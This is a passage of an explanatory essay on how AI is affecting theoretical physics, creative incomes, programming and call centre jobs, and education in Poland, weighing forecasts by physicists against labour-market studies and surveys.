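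This argument is good evidence that AI can't complete physics by thought alone, but it is weaker evidence that AI can't replace theorists, because human theorists need experiments too. A laboratory could in principle test a machine's predictions without employing any theorists. AI is also entering experimental work. Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026) reports that in July the US Department of Energy chose 278 projects for its Genesis Mission, a programme to bring AI into science. One will use AI in the search for a muon turning into an electron, a change so rare that nobody has ever seen it.

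### Forecasts by other scientists

Dragan's remarks give no dates, but some scientists have made dated forecasts. Jared Kaplan, the Anthropic co-founder whose figures on loss and capability appeared above, told Natalie Wolchover of Quanta Magazine that there was an even chance of AI mostly replacing theoretical physicists within two to three years. He said this no later than early February 2026, so the period ends in 2028 or early 2029. Kaplan knows the work, having earned his doctorate in theoretical physics under Nima Arkani-Hamed, one of the field's best-known figures, but he also helps run a company that would profit if his forecast came true.

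The physicist Matt von Hippel answered Kaplan in *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026), a post on his blog 4gravitons. He says he has no special insight into whether AI is close to writing papers as good as those of the top physicists, or whether Kaplan is just hyping his company. As the title indicates, he thinks the timing depends on something other than the technology. There are good grounds for that view, since universities also pay theorists to teach, and a professor with a permanent post will not lose it because a machine writes better papers. Doctoral students and postdocs are more exposed because their contracts last only a few years, and someone has to decide each time whether to hire another.

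In September, von Hippel himself added to the evidence on the technology with an article on Anthropic's website titled "Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops". Loops are successive levels of precision in a particle physics calculation, and the work grows very quickly with each one. Chandra and colleagues cite the article as a case of agents solving a mathematically well-defined problem on their own. Kaplan's forecast therefore looks much stronger for calculation than it did in February, but there is little evidence about the choice of problems and only the first signs of evidence about hiring.

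*Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) describes a careers session at the American Physical Society's Global Physics Summit in Denver, where Matthew Schwartz, a theorist at Harvard, showed early-career physicists a slide that read: "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not." He gave no date for this prediction. The first sentence fits the evidence of 2026. The second is true of physicists working without AI, but a physicist with an AI agent can now do calculations that were out of reach a year ago.

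Piotr Sankowski, a physicist and computer scientist at Dragan's own university, puts more weight on that combination and expects scientists who use AI to replace those who don't. In Science in Poland's *Mathematics will be the first field of knowledge where AI will achieve superhuman capabilities*, he named mathematics, theoretical computer science and programming as the first fields where AI would effectively support scientists, and said superhuman ability in them was only a matter of time. The proofs of 2026 support his forecast about mathematics, but his forecast about scientists is harder to confirm. Sarah Demers, who chairs the physics department at Yale and is helping to write a policy statement on AI in physics, had never typed anything into ChatGPT or Claude when Quanta Magazine interviewed her in September. Senior physicists can evidently still work without these tools, but a student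 looking for a first job may not have that choice.

Marcin Marciniak, dean of mathematics, physics and computer science at the University of Gdańsk, is more sceptical. In naTemat's *AI przejmie kontrolę nad światem?*, he points out that warnings about the destructive power of AI tend to appear just as a company announces a new model, and he attributes much of the alarm to marketing. This is a good reason to discount companies' claims about their products, but a weaker reason to doubt the results of a test that university physicists designed or a proof that outside experts have accepted.

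### How young researchers see their prospects

Until recently, some of Chandra and colleagues' problems would have made good first projects for a new researcher, who would have learned the techniques and perhaps published an original result. Now an agent can produce the result for a few dollars. Chandra and colleagues think supervisors should no longer assign such problems unless everyone understands that the purpose is practice. If new researchers do fewer routine problems, fewer of them could learn to choose good questions, because the people who do that now learned it partly by working through routine ones.

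*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics, where AI has advanced faster than in physics. They came from nearly 60 institutions, and about 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

These expectations do not show that any department has cut a post. Worried people may also have been more willing to answer, and almost all respondents answered before 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results in mathematics. But expectations can change a field before employers act, if talented students leave because they no longer believe there will be a job.

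## What AI means for creative work, employment and education

Dragan has said much less about jobs than about intelligence, at least in statements with a clear speaker and date. The most relevant discussion is "The End of Man", a debate with the Polish science fiction writer Jacek Dukaj on the YouTube channel mk_thisisit. TubeGraph, a website of machine-written video summaries, outlines the debate but gives no date. Such summaries can garble what people said, so they are weaker evidence than a transcript.

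### Dragan's remarks about work

Dragan and Dukaj disagreed about the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to answer messages in Chinese, so well that people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Dukaj defined intelligence as operations on symbols and thought the room illustrated this exactly. Dragan replied that it was nonsense to call the room intelligent. He defined intelligence in terms of analogies and data compression, as in his book. He added that intelligence and consciousness are independent, because an algorithm can compress data without consciousness or emotions.

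If Dragan is right, a profession is not necessarily safe from AI just because machines feel nothing. A model could write a good letter of condolence without feeling grief.

The summary also includes an unattributed forecast that AI's ability to replace people will grow every year. It could just as easily have come from Dukaj, who expected humans to end up subordinate to other beings, so it can't be reliably credited to Dragan. In the debate, Dragan described himself as "irresponsible", uninterested in "the good of humanity" and driven only by curiosity about physics. This may be partly a pose, but it fits how little he has said about what should happen to workers.

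In June 2026, Dragan remarked on Wykop that photography budgets had vanished, without mentioning AI. Users' votes left that answer at minus 34, while his answer about the faster-than-light papers stood at plus 48. They may have disliked his joke about his old earnings, or that he had not said what he earns now. A few dozen votes on one website do not measure public opinion.

### What a portrait is worth

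Expertise can be valuable because it produces good work, because people pay for it, or because it means something to the person who has it or to an audience that wants human work. AI can change one of these values without affecting the others.

Suppose a publisher needs a portrait of a novelist for a book jacket. A photographer spends an afternoon with her, talks until she relaxes, and charges 4,000 zlotys. The publisher could instead upload five phone pictures of her to an image model, ask for a dark, high-contrast portrait, and get a usable one in a few attempts, for a few zlotys. Suppose also that readers who see both can't tell which one the photographer took.

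The two pictures are then equally good for the book jacket. The photographer is as skilled as before, but the publisher has little reason to pay 4,000 zlotys for the picture alone, so the price of an ordinary jacket portrait falls. Photoshop tutorials did something similar to Dragan's own style years ago by teaching amateurs to imitate the "Dragan effect". The look became less rare, though his pictures were no worse.

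The novelist may still prefer the photograph because she remembers the afternoon. Her daughter may want to know how her mother looked that day, but the model's picture shows a moment that never happened. The photographer may love the work. A newspaper has a more practical reason to insist on a photograph, because its readers expect a record of a real event. *Fotografia dokumentalna w erze sztucznej inteligencji* uses interviews with photographers, IT specialists and writers to examine how AI affects the authenticity of documentary photography.

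Dragan's claims about analogy and compression, in the 2025 book and the undated debate, concern the quality of what a machine can produce, while his Wykop remark concerns price. He comes closest to addressing what a skill means to the person who has it when he says that curiosity drives him, because a curious physicist still has a reason to understand black holes after a machine has understood them. The album of old portraits he began in 2026 makes sense in a similar way, because he met David Lynch in 2005, which an image model could not have done.

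Blind tests compare the quality of products without revealing who made them. The debate with Dukaj touched on experiments in which AI gave patients more competent and empathetic answers than doctors did. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), John Ayers and colleagues asked health professionals to compare doctors' and ChatGPT's replies to 195 questions from a public internet forum, without telling them which was which. The professionals preferred ChatGPT's reply in 79% of their evaluations. The doctors had answered strangers online, probably in a hurry, so the result is weak evidence about consultations. The study also didn't test whether patients would feel the same comfort if they knew that a machine had written the reply.

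*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with almost 3,000 people. Participants valued art less when it was labelled as AI-made, even when they said they could not distinguish it from human work. This supports the idea that an audience can want human work for its own sake. But rating a human picture higher in an experiment costs nothing, and a publisher with a small budget may still choose a cheaper AI picture.

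### Creative incomes

Photographers may now lose work to image models, as painters once did to photography. In the 1840s and 1850s, cheap photographic portraits took away most of the market for painted miniatures. Some miniaturists became photographers or coloured photographs by hand. Painting survived as an art, but that did little to help miniaturists earn a living.

In *Is generative AI a job killer?* (2025), Hui and Reshef compared freelancers on the hiring website Upwork in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after companies released new text and image generators in 2022. Freelancers in the exposed occupations got about 2% fewer contracts and earned about 5% less, which implies that the average contract brought in about 3% less. Experienced freelancers who charged more for better work suffered especially, as one would expect if AI had made good work less scarce.

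A 5% fall in income is far from replacement. The study also measures income on only one platform, soon after the first popular tools appeared. Designers who lost Upwork contracts may have found clients elsewhere, and today's far better models may have larger effects.

Translators have worked with capable machines for longer. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Frey and Llanos-Paredes compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that without machine translation there would have been about 28,000 more translator jobs by 2023. Most of the loss is therefore jobs that were never created, which a count of dismissals would miss. The estimate depends on how well the comparison separates the effect of machine translation from other differences between the markets.

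In *Rola sztucznej inteligencji w pracy grafika cyfrowego*, Żelazek (2025) surveyed digital artists in Poland about whether they use AI and whether it takes their work. The artists were cautious about the tools, and one of their main worries was a loss of authenticity, which concerns the meaning of the work more than the income from it. A survey of opinions can't show how many commissions the artists have lost, and those who had already left the trade for lack of work are the hardest to reach.

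### Programmers and call centre workers

Programming is a good test of what happens when a machine becomes skilled at intellectual work, because AI is very good at it and companies keep detailed records of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) per developer did double. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not obviously collapse. But developers who know that managers are counting pull requests may divide the same work into smaller ones.

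According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. At 180%, developers did more than twice as much coding per release as before. Some of the extra coding may have improved programs without adding releases. The rest may have been waiting for review or gone into software that nobody wanted.

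Neither study shows how many programmers a company needs. That number depends on the demand for software and on how many people it takes to review the code. If review is the bottleneck, an experienced programmer's judgement may become more valuable and the ability to write routine code less so.

Call centre figures are more direct evidence of whether AI replaces workers because they measure the number of jobs. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. The timing suggests that chatbots may have replaced some workers, but companies also close call centres when they move work to cheaper countries or when customers switch to apps.

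In the Philippines, a major centre of the industry, contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to an industry association figure reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, 2026). The association lobbies for the industry, and its figure includes accounting and other office workers as well as people who answer phones. Employment can also grow in one low-cost country while falling worldwide.

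Revelio Labs also followed workers who left. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of those who moved on took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Their experience with angry customers was presumably still useful, but employers paid less for it. Unemployment figures would not include that loss.

### Choosing what to learn

Students have to choose a field years before they know what its skills will earn, and American students have become much less willing to choose computing. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, although total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. The drop over two years was 18%, which implies a fall of about 7% in the first year. Graduate enrolment fell by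 27% over the two years, but graduate programmes also depend heavily on foreign students, who have visas to worry about.

Enrolment reflects students' expectations, which can be wrong. If too many students avoid computing, employers may be short of programmers in 2030 even if each programmer does much more. If AI takes over most programming by then, the students who chose something else will have been right, but for reasons that could not be found in today's employment figures.

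Lists of safe occupations offer limited help. TVP Info reports that research by the Polish Economic Institute puts cleaners and machine operators among the workers least threatened by AI, and that the OECD adds dancers and fitness trainers. Intellectual work is more exposed because AI can do it without a robot. But these rankings estimate what AI might affect and do not count the people whom employers have stopped hiring. They also do not account for how crowded a safe trade would become if everyone moved into it.

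In naTemat's *Bezpieczny zawód dla młodych w erze AI?*, the AI researcher Aleksandra Przegalińska calls it a mistake to choose a career only out of fear of AI. She argues that young people should also consider how much the work matters in everyday life. This is sensible advice, but a student with savings or a well-paid partner can follow it more easily than one without.

Dragan discussed education in his 2024 interview for the Nicolaus Copernicus Superior School, but the school's announcement does not include his advice. His theory that intelligence consists of seeing analogies suggests, though he may not agree, that schools should spend less time on isolated facts and more on showing pupils when two problems have the same structure. This would make pupils better thinkers, but it would not guarantee them paid intellectual work, since Dragan holds that machines can see analogies too.

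Others in Poland have made explicit proposals. The Polish Academy of Sciences white paper *Sztuczna inteligencja w polskiej szkole* (2025) describes Polish schools as adrift in a crisis of civilisation and calls for new goals and more individual and interactive teaching. Turzyński (2023), who teaches physics at the University of Warsaw, had earlier given a practical argument for such teaching. He asked whether he should keep improving his teaching or prepare to grow artichokes, which should do better in Poland as the climate warms. He chose teaching because in conversation he can see how students understand a new concept and correct them as they form it. He also encouraged them to check his claims online during class.

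Turzyński wrote in June 2023, when chatbots were far weaker. An AI tutor can now also patiently respond to students' mistakes and ask them to explain their reasoning, so his argument is less convincing as a claim about quality. A student may still work harder for a teacher who knows them and will notice if they give up.

Most Polish schools have hardly begun to test any of this. Skowroński (2026), in *What AI Has Really Changed in Polish Schools*, cites a study by NASK, a state research institute, of nearly 1,000 teachers of grades 4 to 8. Three out of four did not use generative AI in their work, and only 6% used it regularly. In a study for Epson in September 2025, 78% of Polish educators said they saw their students using AI. The two studies asked different groups different questions, and the 78% figure does not show how many students use AI. Even so, many pupils are probably more familiar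 with these tools than the teachers who advise them on careers.
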